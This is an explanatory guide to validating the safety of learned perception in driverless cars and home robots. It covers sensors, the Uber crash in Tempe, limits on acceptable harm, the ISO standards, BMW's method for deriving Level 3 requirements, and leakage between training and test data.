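# How to validate the safety of learned perception in driverless cars and home robots

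## What a perception system does and why ordinary software testing does not suffice

A driverless car or a home robot acts on a description of its surroundings that its computer produces from sensor data many times a second. The sensors and the trained models that produce this description make up the perception system. Validating it means gathering evidence that a machine acting on the description will be safe enough for a stated use. Routine engineering methods are not enough because nobody can write down the right output for every possible input, and the models also make mistakes at rates that change with the light, the weather and the street. These machines are already in use. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, reported more than 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026),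 and robot vacuums and indoor cameras perform simpler perception tasks in homes.

### From sensor to steering

If a child steps out between two parked vans at dusk, thirty metres ahead of a driverless car travelling at 30 mph, the car will cover that distance in a little over two seconds.

The car's cameras record light reflected from the scene. They capture enough colour and detail for the system to read a sign or tell a red traffic light from a green one, but a flat image gives distance only indirectly, and there is less light to record at dusk. Lidar supplies its own light by sending out laser pulses, and it times each echo to measure the distance to the point that reflected it. Together, these points form a three-dimensional outline of the child and the vans, without their colours. Radar does the same with radio waves. Its outline is coarser, but the frequency shift of an echo gives an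 object's speed toward or away from the car, and radio waves pass through rain, fog and dust that would obscure a camera's view.

Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. The views overlap because the sensors fail in different circumstances. Waymo (2026) argues that when bad weather limits a camera, lidar and radar can still return useful data. Waymo is hardly a neutral judge, since it has built its business on that mix of sensors. Tesla relies on cameras alone, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

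The raw data then goes through several steps. Detection picks out a cluster of pixels and points as an object and puts a box around it. Classification gives the box a label, such as pedestrian or vehicle. Tracking links the box to the one in the previous frame and calculates a speed and a heading from the change in position. Prediction uses the label and the track to estimate where the child will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of her, and control turns the plan into braking and steering.

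A perception system can make two kinds of detection error. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the system fails to report a real object or hazard in time. Detecting a child when she is only five metres away, for example, is too late to help her. A false detection, or false positive, occurs when the system reports an object or hazard that is not there. A car that brakes hard in response can be hit from behind, so making the detector more sensitive is not enough to make the car safe.

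A planner with no human to fall back on needs the position, speed and class of each nearby object. Position and speed determine whether two paths will cross, and class matters because children and vans move differently. The planner also needs information about where else the car could go, which a list of objects does not provide. Many systems therefore also compute an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the car into cells and estimates what, if anything, fills each one.

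Some of the space around a car is hidden from its sensors. A second before the child steps out, the data don't show whether the gap between the vans is free or occupied. A planner that treats unknown space as free will drive past the vans at full speed, even if perception has reported every visible object correctly. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, used a similar case, an object appearing from behind a parked car, to explain why the fast part of Waymo's system has to be quick and accurate. Speed helps once the object appears, but the planner can slow the car for the gap beforehand only if the perception system reports it as unknown.

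Home devices need less from perception than cars do. A robot vacuum has to know where it is in the room, what is in its way and where the stairs begin. It is light and slow and can stop at any moment, so bumping into a chair leg does no harm, though it helps if the vacuum can tell a sock from pet waste. A fixed home camera has no moving parts to control and only detects people, pets or parcels. Its errors cause harm through the people who rely on its alerts, or who have stopped reading them because most were false. A household robot with arms has needs closer to a car's, because it must locate a person's hand as well as a knife.

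### One network instead of a chain

This chain of steps is known as a modular design. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe its long-standing weakness in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*: noise in perception grows as it passes through the later stages, and interfaces designed by hand break down in unusual scenes. The interfaces also lose information. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a detector typically passes on a box and a label without the context, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at her phone.

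An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network that goes from sensor data to a planned path or control commands. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, from 1989. It fed a 30 by 32 camera image and an 8 by 32 laser range image into a network with 29 hidden units, and the 46 output units encoded how sharply to turn. Today's networks are many orders of magnitude larger. Vision-language-action (VLA) models add language. A model trained on images and text interprets the scene, and an attached component converts the result into movement. One such model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, takes video from up to seven cameras, and outputs a trajectory and a written explanation of the driving decision.

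With a modular design, a tester can compare the list of objects with what was on the road and find out which step failed. A pure end-to-end model produces no such list, so the tester can only examine the driving. NVIDIA presents the written explanation as a way to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. It may help, but the same network produces the explanation, so testers must still check whether even a plausible one matches what determined the trajectory.

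Waymo uses a hybrid system. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions and another, a vision-language model, that interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Engineers train the whole system as one network, but it still outputs explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are still building such systems. Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour the company with the longest record, and that Waymo's experience does not settle the question. Testing a network without intermediate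 outputs is a harder measurement problem than comparing lists of objects.

### The Tempe crash

The best-documented example of an error spreading through a modular system is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data.

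| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
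| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early, and the system tracked her until the impact. The failure was in how Uber's software used an object's class to predict its path. It based predictions on the object's past positions and on a goal that depended on its class, but it discarded the past positions whenever the class changed. Each new label therefore made the software treat the moving woman as stationary, although a straight line through her successive positions would have pointed into the car's lane. When a label lasted long enough for a track to build up again, the class's goal determined the prediction. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally travel along it, so the predicted path ran parallel to the car. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as static. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no provision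 for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

A calculation shows that this delay left the car too little distance to stop. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, which it would cover in just over two seconds at that speed. The woman was roughly 110 metres away at the first radar detection, but only about 22 metres away when the system first registered her as fully in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact.

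Even then the car did not brake. Uber had worried that false detections would set off violent manoeuvres, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the system's limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It was travelling at 39 mph when the operator touched the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

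The crash had causes besides perception. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during automated driving. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

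After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Uber then replayed the sensor data through the new version and told the agency that the car would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is a good result, but it covers a single event that the engineers already knew about, so it is no evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar one.

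The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so every component was working in the ordinary sense. Uber's fleet had already driven the same route about 50,000 times. A test that checked only whether the system detected an object at 100 metres would have recorded this encounter as a success.

### Why there is no complete specification

Ordinary software testing starts from a requirement, such as that a brake controller must apply pressure within a set number of milliseconds of a signal. The tester sends the signal and measures the delay. If the controller is late, a programmer finds the faulty line of code and fixes it. With enough time, testers can cover every branch of the code.

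A trained model lacks most of what this procedure relies on. Nobody can translate "detect every pedestrian" into a rule about pixels that includes a man in a wheelchair, a child in a dinosaur costume and a woman half hidden by a bicycle but excludes the figure on a poster. A finite set of training examples stands in for that rule. There is also no faulty line of code to fix, so engineers respond to a failure by adding data and retraining the model, which changes its output on other inputs too and can break cases that used to pass.

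Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, encountered this problem while preparing BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road. They give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road. They write that no current perception system can meet it "with probability 1". Intensive testing will always find violations, and improving the system makes them rarer but never rules them out under some new combination of circumstances. They criticise ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic faults, for expecting developers to resolve every error they identify. For perception, it is more useful to ask how often errors occur and what consequences they have.

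How often a perception system fails depends heavily on the surroundings. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) connects known weaknesses of neural networks to hazards on the road. A network can fail on scenes unlike its training data or deliver the right answer too late to brake. It can report with high confidence a pedestrian floating in mid-air, and a sticker on a vehicle can make it report an empty road. The paper identifies these failures through a structured analysis of what could happen and does not count actual incidents, so testers can use it to decide what to test but not to estimate failure rates.

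A triggering condition is a circumstance that makes a fault-free system perceive or act wrongly. Examples are low sun and, in Tempe, a person wheeling a bicycle across a dark road. An average miss rate can hide the effect of such conditions. In an invented example, a model misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, and 2 per cent of encounters happen in low sun. The model could have that average while missing one in 100,000 in ordinary light and one in 20 in low sun. The misses would also come in clusters, because low sun affects many consecutive frames.

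Developers narrow the problem by specifying an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is meant to operate, such as roads, speeds, weather or rooms. BMW's system was designed for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where pedestrians are rare. The ODD of Uber's system in Tempe was much wider and covered mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in anything short of heavy rain or snow. The fatal collision happened within that ODD. After defining an ODD, developers still have to work out everything that can happen within it.

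### Chance and ignorance

Perception is unpredictable partly because of randomness in the world, which engineers call aleatoric uncertainty. Werling and colleagues give the example of whether a pedestrian will step into the lane in the next minute. Recording more traffic does not reduce this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, and more data does reduce it. Their example is the diameter of the wheels, which a car needs to compute its speed. The estimate is poor just after the car starts and improves with every measurement.

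Any error rate involves both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a sensor misses pedestrians with some fixed probability *p*. Whether it misses the next one is a matter of chance, but *p* has a definite value that the tester does not know. Werling and colleagues imagine 1,000 representative encounters in which one sensor missed nobody, another missed one pedestrian and a third missed two. The first sensor's record does not show that it never fails. Their estimate of *p* after *k* misses in *n* encounters works out to (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which follows from treating every value of *p* as equally likely at first and then updating on the record. This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002 for the three sensors. Another thousand encounters without a miss would roughly halve the first figure but would not make the next child between the vans any easier to foresee.

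The data must be representative, because a thousand encounters in dry daylight teach the tester almost nothing about low sun. The border between ignorance and chance can also move. Misses in fog look like chance until someone measures visibility and finds that nearly all of them occur below a certain distance. Werling and colleagues concede that the two are sometimes hard to separate, and that the risk calculation doesn't depend on separating them because both enter it as probabilities. The distinction still helps the tester decide whether to collect more or better-chosen data, which reduces ignorance, or to lower the speed, add another sensor or narrow the ODD, which addresses chance.

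To validate perception, the developer first sets a limit on the harm the whole machine may cause and derives from it what perception has to achieve within the ODD. The developer then builds test data, measures how much of the ODD they cover, measures perception errors weighted by the harm they can do, and searches in simulation for rare failures that recorded data lack. Statistical analysis shows how much evidence is needed to support a claimed failure rate. This is usually more than anyone can collect before release, so the machine also carries monitors that check perception during use and trigger a fallback. The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument backed by all this evidence, which has to persuade a sceptical reader that the system is safe enough for its stated use. After release, the developer tests the argument against experience in the field and returns to earlier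 steps. The same process applies to vacuums, mowers, cameras and household robots, but the harms differ and there is much less data.

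## Deriving perception requirements from a limit on harm

The requirements for a perception system come from what the whole machine has to do. The developer states where the machine will operate, lists what could go wrong there and decides how much harm is acceptable. The developer then divides that amount among the hazards and uses each share to work out what perception must detect, how far away, how quickly and how reliably. In practice, the developer repeats these steps several times, changing the product when no sensor could keep the harm from a hazard within its share.

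### Conditions and hazards

An ODD has to be specific enough for a tester to decide whether a given moment lies inside it. Werling and colleagues give the example of a traffic-jam system for German motorways, which follows the vehicle ahead by day, by night and in tunnels. It stays off or asks the driver to take over in rain, near construction sites and once the jam clears. If the driver doesn't respond, it stops in its lane. Perception therefore doesn't have to support driving in rain or through roadworks, but it does have to recognise both so that the system can avoid driving in them.

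EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, describes how to derive a list of scenarios from an ODD. The manufacturer lists the road layout, the environmental conditions and the objects that may appear, then what each object might do and how the car should respond. In the regulation's example table, the car should yield, slow down or stop for a pedestrian crossing inside or outside a crosswalk, and for a cyclist crossing outside one. A similar table for Tempe would have included a person crossing away from a crosswalk, and would have shown that the car should brake for a woman pushing a bicycle whichever class she is assigned.

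The regulation calls these ordinary encounters nominal scenarios. Manufacturers must also include critical scenarios, which add extreme values or poor visibility to nominal scenarios, and failure scenarios, in which part of the system breaks down. The values should cover what is reasonably foreseeable, even if no database contains an example yet.

Hazard analysis then pairs each scenario with a wrong behaviour, such as braking late for a stopped car. Werling and colleagues leave out causes at this stage, which keeps the list of hazards short enough to work through. Rain makes late braking more likely, but in their analysis it does not change the consequences of failing to brake, so it gets no separate entry. They know of no method that guarantees a complete list, even for a system that drives only in motorway traffic jams.

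### How much harm is acceptable

A risk acceptance criterion is the highest rate of harm at which the developer may release the whole system. Road authorities want a figure for the remaining risk that they can explain to politicians and the public, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). There are several ways to set the criterion, and they can give quite different limits.

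A common limit on harm is a positive risk balance, which means that the system must cause fewer injuries and deaths than human drivers would. For their motorway example, Werling and colleagues assume 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours of manual driving, or 1.5 severe or fatal injuries per 10 million hours. The system's rate, multiplied by a safety factor greater than one, must stay below that figure. The same test applies separately to deaths and to injuries of any severity.

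The result depends heavily on which human drivers the developer chooses for comparison, and also on which crashes count. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a national fatality rate, because the comparison should reflect the ODD. It also raises the option of comparing the system only with unimpaired drivers, a harder standard to beat than an average that includes drunk drivers. Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, so a fair comparison has to leave the same kind of collisions out of the human record.

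Average harm can also fall while some people face more of it. A car that halved deaths among its passengers but doubled them among pedestrians could still reduce total deaths. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a net comparison with human drivers is not sufficient. Its reasons include such transfers of risk, negligence and equity. The point about negligence seems right, because a driver who runs a red light cannot defend herself by showing that she crashes less often than most people.

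An absolute limit on the death rate avoids the argument over which drivers to compare the system with. The minimum endogenous mortality rule, for example, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allows a single technology to add a small fraction of it. Werling and colleagues take a twentieth and assume 400 hours of driving a year, which gives 2.5 deaths per 100 million hours. In their motorway example, human drivers cause only one death per 100 million hours, so a system that just met the limit would be two and a half times as deadly. On roads where humans do much worse, the same limit could keep a system off the market even if it were safer than human drivers.

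Regulators mostly prefer a third formula, the absence of unreasonable risk. The first global UN rules for fully automated driving, adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to demonstrate this and require the system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The unreasonable-risk formula leaves room for objections that an average would hide, but it contains no number from which an engineer could derive a miss rate. A proposal to amend UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which accompanies the rules, treats the "competent and careful" driver as a general concept and lets manufacturers explain how they apply it, without presuming any approach better than another. A proposal from the engineering society SAE, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), offers a circular test, under which a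 performance issue would count as an unreasonable risk only when its frequency and severity "present an unreasonable risk".

The vagueness is partly deliberate. Session reports published with UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe draft rules that rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. Among older rules, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping has a related gap. Like the EU regulation, it uses human performance as a baseline, but only the EU text ties that baseline to the system's ODD, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025).

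To derive requirements, a developer needs a numerical limit on harm. A human baseline matched to the ODD is the easiest to defend, but it should not be the only criterion. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes a global criterion for the vehicle's overall operation and further criteria for individual scenarios. A separate limit for collisions with pedestrians would stop a developer from offsetting extra pedestrian deaths with safer motorway driving.

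### From the limit to a requirement

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) sets out what a perception requirement should contain. For pedestrians, it lists what the system must report, such as position, size, movement and activity, and the conditions that may make these harder to perceive, such as darkness, clothing and partial concealment. For each scenario, it gives a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing.

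Only some of the pedestrians in view need this treatment. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) counts an object as relevant if the car would have to respond to it under minimum rules of behaviour. This includes someone walking toward the lane but excludes someone sitting on a distant balcony. Using minimum rules keeps the requirement valid for different planners.

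The range follows from the stopping distance. A machine travelling at speed *v* covers *vt* during the delay *t* between an object becoming detectable and the start of braking, and then *v*²/(2*a*) while braking at a deceleration *a*. The table uses an assumed delay of half a second.

| Machine and speed | Braking (m/s²) | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 50 km/h | 6 | 6.9 m | 16.1 m | 23 m |
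| Car, 100 km/h | 6 | 13.9 m | 64.3 m | 78 m |
| Car, 50 km/h, slippery road | 3 | 6.9 m | 32.2 m | 39 m |
| Home robot, 0.3 m/s | 1 | 0.15 m | 0.045 m | 20 cm |

Doubling the car's speed more than triples the required range, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Most of the home robot's stopping distance comes from the delay before braking, so faster processing would help it more than better brakes. Rain lengthens the car's stopping distance and can also shorten the distance at which its sensors detect things, so a requirement that treats these two effects as unrelated will be too lenient.

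The pedestrian may also be outside the lane when the car has to react. At 50 km/h, a car that did not brake would reach a point 23 metres ahead in about 1.7 seconds, while a person walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover 2.5 metres. The perception system therefore has to report her while she is still 2.5 metres to the side, and estimate her speed and direction well enough to show that the paths will cross. Each extra tenth of a second it takes to confirm the detection adds 1.4 metres to the range it needs. Position errors also add to that range, so a system that may be wrong by a metre along the road needs to detect her at 24 metres.

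The risk limit determines how reliable perception must be. Suppose a pedestrian enters the car's path once per 1,000 hours, and misses may cause at most one collision per 10 million hours. That allows one such collision per 10,000 encounters. If every miss, including a report that comes too late, leads to a collision, perception may miss the pedestrian in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters.

That figure changes with its assumptions. If half the pedestrians the system missed got out of the way, it could miss 1 in 5,000. If the same limit had to cover ten equally frequent scenarios, each would get a tenth of it and the permitted probability would fall to 1 in 100,000. *The missing link* (2021) gives the general form of the calculation. The crash rate from one kind of perception error is the rate of the hazardous scenario, times the probability of the error in that scenario, times the probability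 that the error leads to a crash. The developer also has to show that the list of dangerous errors is complete, because the calculation can't establish that.

The third factor depends on the surrounding traffic and the rest of the car. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimated it from recorded driving on German highways and concluded that limiting collisions to one per million hours would require a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵. That result is specific to those highways and that way of counting errors, so a developer elsewhere should redo the calculation rather than copy the target.

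False detections need a separate limit, set as a rate per hour, because a car can brake for an object that isn't there at any time, whereas it can miss a pedestrian only when one is present. Suppose another vehicle follows the car closely for half of the driving time and, when it does, runs into the car in one out of 50 false emergency stops. One in 100 false emergency stops then causes a collision, so to keep such collisions to one per 10 million hours, the car may make at most one false emergency stop per 100,000 hours.

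### What the standards leave open

Two international standards divide the causes of harm between them. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken circuit or a programming error. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's scheme for ranking hazards. Analysts put each hazard into classes for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and how hard it is for people to control (up to 3). Adding the three class numbers gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 7 means integrity level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

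The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check a component. At level B, for example, the simple program that compares three sensor channels in BMW's framework must undergo automated code analysis and tests that reach every line and branch. These measures find bugs but don't address triggering conditions such as low sun. Analysts following ISO 26262 also assume that the specification is already safe. Werling and colleagues give potholes as an example. If nobody specified that the car must slow for bad road surfaces, the analysts will never look at what happens when it doesn't.

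ISO 21448 covers risks that arise when nothing has broken, from triggering conditions, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how the standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to change the system to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios, and run tests to search for unknown ones. The standard also requires a criterion for the remaining risk, and targets for showing that the system meets it.

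Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how ISO 21448 can cover a hazard that ISO 26262 does not. They analysed a feature that lets a supervising driver take her hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Under ISO 26262, the feature needed only ordinary quality management because the driver remains responsible. But its perception software could mistake an unsuitable road for a suitable one, and the car could then signal that she can let go when she needs to steer. Under ISO 21448, this hazard required further risk assessment. They assumed the risk was too high without measuring it, so their analysis shows a gap in the classification but not how often drivers get hurt.

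Neither standard explains how to turn a limit for the vehicle into a limit for perception. This matters less for driver assistance. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once per 1,000 hours because the driver will usually correct it. A manufacturer can demonstrate that rate by driving the complete car, without working out what each component contributed. A Level 3 system drives by itself within its ODD while the driver looks away, so the permitted failure rate is far lower, and tests of the complete car cannot demonstrate it. ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the vehicle's limit in this case but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on AI in vehicles, assumes that someone has already done it.

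A universal table for converting a limit on harm into a permitted miss rate would be hard to write, because the rate depends on how often pedestrians appear in a particular ODD, how the planner reacts and how many sensor failures the car can tolerate. A standard can require the calculation, but the numbers in it apply to only one product.

### BMW's answer for Level 3

Werling and colleagues' framework for BMW's traffic-jam system fills this gap by calculating the injury rate separately for each hazardous scenario. That rate is the frequency of the scenario, times the probability that the car behaves wrongly in it, times the probability that this leads to a collision, times the probability that the collision causes an injury. The engineers give each scenario a provisional share of the total limit and solve for the permitted probability of wrong behaviour. Scenario frequencies come from fleet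 data, and injury risk comes from crash statistics and simulations. BMW's engineers chose the published numbers as clear illustrations rather than realistic estimates.

Some hazards are so rare that the car doesn't need to respond to them. A tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause about 6 severe injuries in 10 billion hours even if the car never reacted, and the engineers accept that. Other hazards lead them to change the product, for example by dropping automatic lane changes if the feature would require an unrealistically low failure rate. Narrowing the ODD is often the most effective measure, but it can make the criterion stricter, because human drivers may crash less often in the easier conditions that remain.

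When neither course works, the hazard becomes a safety requirement. In the main example, once every 50 hours the vehicle ahead swerves around a car that has stopped partly in the lane. If the BMW doesn't react, it always hits the stopped car, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the limit for this scenario is one death per billion hours, the BMW must not fail to respond properly in more than 1 of 2 million encounters. No single sensor channel is likely to be that reliable, so the BMW brakes when two of three channels, based on camera, lidar and radar, call for it.

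The engineers then measure each channel's detection distance instead of scoring it pass or fail. A channel that detects the obstacle five metres too late fails the requirement, but the car may still brake enough to turn a fatal collision into a minor one. The engineers model how detection distance varies with factors such as speed and the obstacle's position, then simulate many encounters and add up the injuries.

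In the worked example, the first design causes about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours from this scenario alone, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios. The main cause is the car's own speed, but the engineers reject a lower top speed because it would make the system unavailable too often. They also keep the filter that delays detection, because it prevents false braking. In the fleet data, the obstacle is usually a car trying to leave a queue in the next lane, so the engineers limit how much faster the BMW may drive than the traffic in that lane. This reduces the risk to an acceptable level without any improvement in perception.

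This is a strong argument for deriving requirements from harm, because an engineer who looked only at detection scores would have kept trying to improve the sensors. However, the framework depends on extensive fleet data and a list of hazards that may be incomplete. It also has to leave programming errors to the rules of ISO 26262, because no accepted method can give them a probability. Finally, it requires outputs that engineers can measure separately, so the developer of a pure end-to-end model would have to set the limit on trajectories instead.

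### Requirements that go out of date

A derived requirement is valid only while its assumptions hold, and the constant changes to perception software can break them. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025 about how companies keep requirements up to date. They use "requirements debt" to mean the missing, vague or outdated requirements that accumulate when companies fail to do this.

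Semantic drift occurs when engineers retrain or extend a model until its documentation no longer describes what it does. Requirements can also be left incomplete when a team adds a function, such as predicting where pedestrians will go. The team assumes that the predictions must be timely and accurate but doesn't specify how timely or accurate, so testers have nothing to test against. New sensors cause similar problems if teams update the hardware specification without recalibrating the software that combines the data. Validation then falls behind because updates arrive faster than engineers can repeat the tests.

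If a larger network raises the car's delay from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, the car needs about 8 more metres of detection range to stop in time at 100 km/h. The 78 metres calculated for the old network, if still in the requirements document, would then be too short, even if the new network scored better on every detection benchmark.

Sixteen interviews, mostly with people connected to the Swedish car industry, can show how such gaps arise but not how common they are. Saeeda and Abraham also link requirements debt to more missed and false detections, but they did not measure either. Some of their categories have little evidence behind them, including one about new computing hardware that is based on a single remark about quantum computers.

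One machine-learning engineer said the main requirement was that a more important improvement elsewhere should justify any regression. Teams that retrain large models probably have to work this way, but somebody must decide what counts as more important. If the team has documented a limit on harm for each scenario, it can check whether a model that detects cyclists better and pedestrians worse stays within the limit for pedestrians. If it does not, the team must lower another scenario's limit to make up the difference or reject the update.

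## Building test data and measuring what it covers

To check a requirement such as one miss in 10,000 encounters, the developer needs a test set of recorded encounters. It contains sensor recordings and labels that give the position and class of each object at each moment. Testers run the perception system on the recordings and compare its output with the labels. The result can be misleading if the recordings resemble the training data too closely or the labels are wrong, and it does not measure performance in conditions that nobody recorded.

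### Specifying and collecting the data

The developer first writes down what the recordings must contain. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) separates requirements on the labelled objects from requirements on the surroundings. Requirements on the objects might set a minimum number of different traffic lights. Counting images instead would be misleading, because a car that waits at a red light for a minute, recording ten images a second, collects 600 images of the same light. They might also require annotators to note how much of each pedestrian is visible. Requirements on the surroundings might set distances to drive in each country, by day and by night, in towns and on motorways.

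The specification also has to match the requirement. A car at 50 km/h needs to detect a pedestrian at least 23 metres away, so a test set labelled only out to 20 metres could not show whether it does.

Ordinary driving covers common conditions quickly and rare ones very slowly. If 2 per cent of pedestrian encounters happen in low sun and 1 per cent involve a wheelchair, independently of each other, one encounter in 5,000 combines the two. Collecting 100 such cases would take about half a million encounters. Developers therefore send cars out at sunset, stage scenes on a test track or generate them in simulation.

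Deliberately collecting rare conditions makes the overall miss rate on a test set differ from the rate on the road. The model in the earlier low-sun example would miss one pedestrian in 40 on a test set recorded half in low sun, but one in 1,000 on the road. To estimate the road rate, the tester has to measure the miss rate in each condition separately and weight it by how often that condition occurs in the ODD.

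### Keeping test and training data apart

Developers usually divide their recordings into training data, validation data for choosing between versions of a model, and test data for the final measurement. Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training. Copying a file into both the training and test data causes leakage, and randomly splitting video frames between them has nearly the same effect because consecutive frames are almost identical.

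Babu, Pandey and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners at a carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026). One data scientist counted even "very similar" data as leakage. Machine-learning engineers saw it as a matter of splitting data correctly, while design and verification engineers talked about whether the data were representative. Teams mostly noticed leakage when a result looked odd, and relied on experience to prevent it. Ten interviews at one company can't show how common this is. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) uses perceptual hashing to detect leakage. The method reduces each image to a short code that changes only slightly when the image does, so two images whose codes differ in only a few bits are probably near-duplicates.

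Hashing won't reliably catch a second drive down the same street on another day. nuScenes, a widely used dataset from Boston and Singapore, separated its training and test recordings by time, but *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that 85.5 per cent of its test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. A model that maps the road from sensor data can therefore score well on the test by recognising the place and recalling its map. When the researchers divided the data by location instead, some models lost more than 45 points on a 100-point accuracy score.

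The same problem affects end-to-end driving models. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) examined NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores the trajectories such models plan for recorded scenes. They found that 89.6 per cent of its test scenes lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split with an overlap of 0.2 per cent and trained each model once on each split. They then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training, although the version trained on the old split had often seen the same place on another drive.

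The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when trained on the new split. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. DiffusionDrive lost the most. Its score fell by 6.9 points where a drive in the old training set had passed the same spot in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere. It scored zero in 10.6 per cent of scenes, up from 5.4 per cent. Models trained on the old split even drew roads outside the cameras' view.

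Poh and colleagues also scored each version on its own split's test set, as a benchmark normally would, which hid most of this drop. The three models lost only 0.3 to 2.1 points, because the two test sets contained different scenes. They cite a conflicting earlier experiment, in which one of the three models did no worse in Pittsburgh after researchers removed that city from its training data. That experiment used a benchmark that partly consists of computer-rendered views. When Poh and colleagues repeated it on recorded scenes with the other two models, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. They did not test whether the drop also occurs with rendered views.

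A robotaxi company that operates on a fixed set of mapped streets can reasonably test on those streets, provided the test drives are separate from the training drives. To claim that the car is safe in a new city, the company needs test data from places the model has never seen.

### Errors in the labels

Most labels start with people, often at an outside company, drawing boxes around objects. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian and the perception system misses her too, the test records no error. If the system detects her, the test counts the detection as false.

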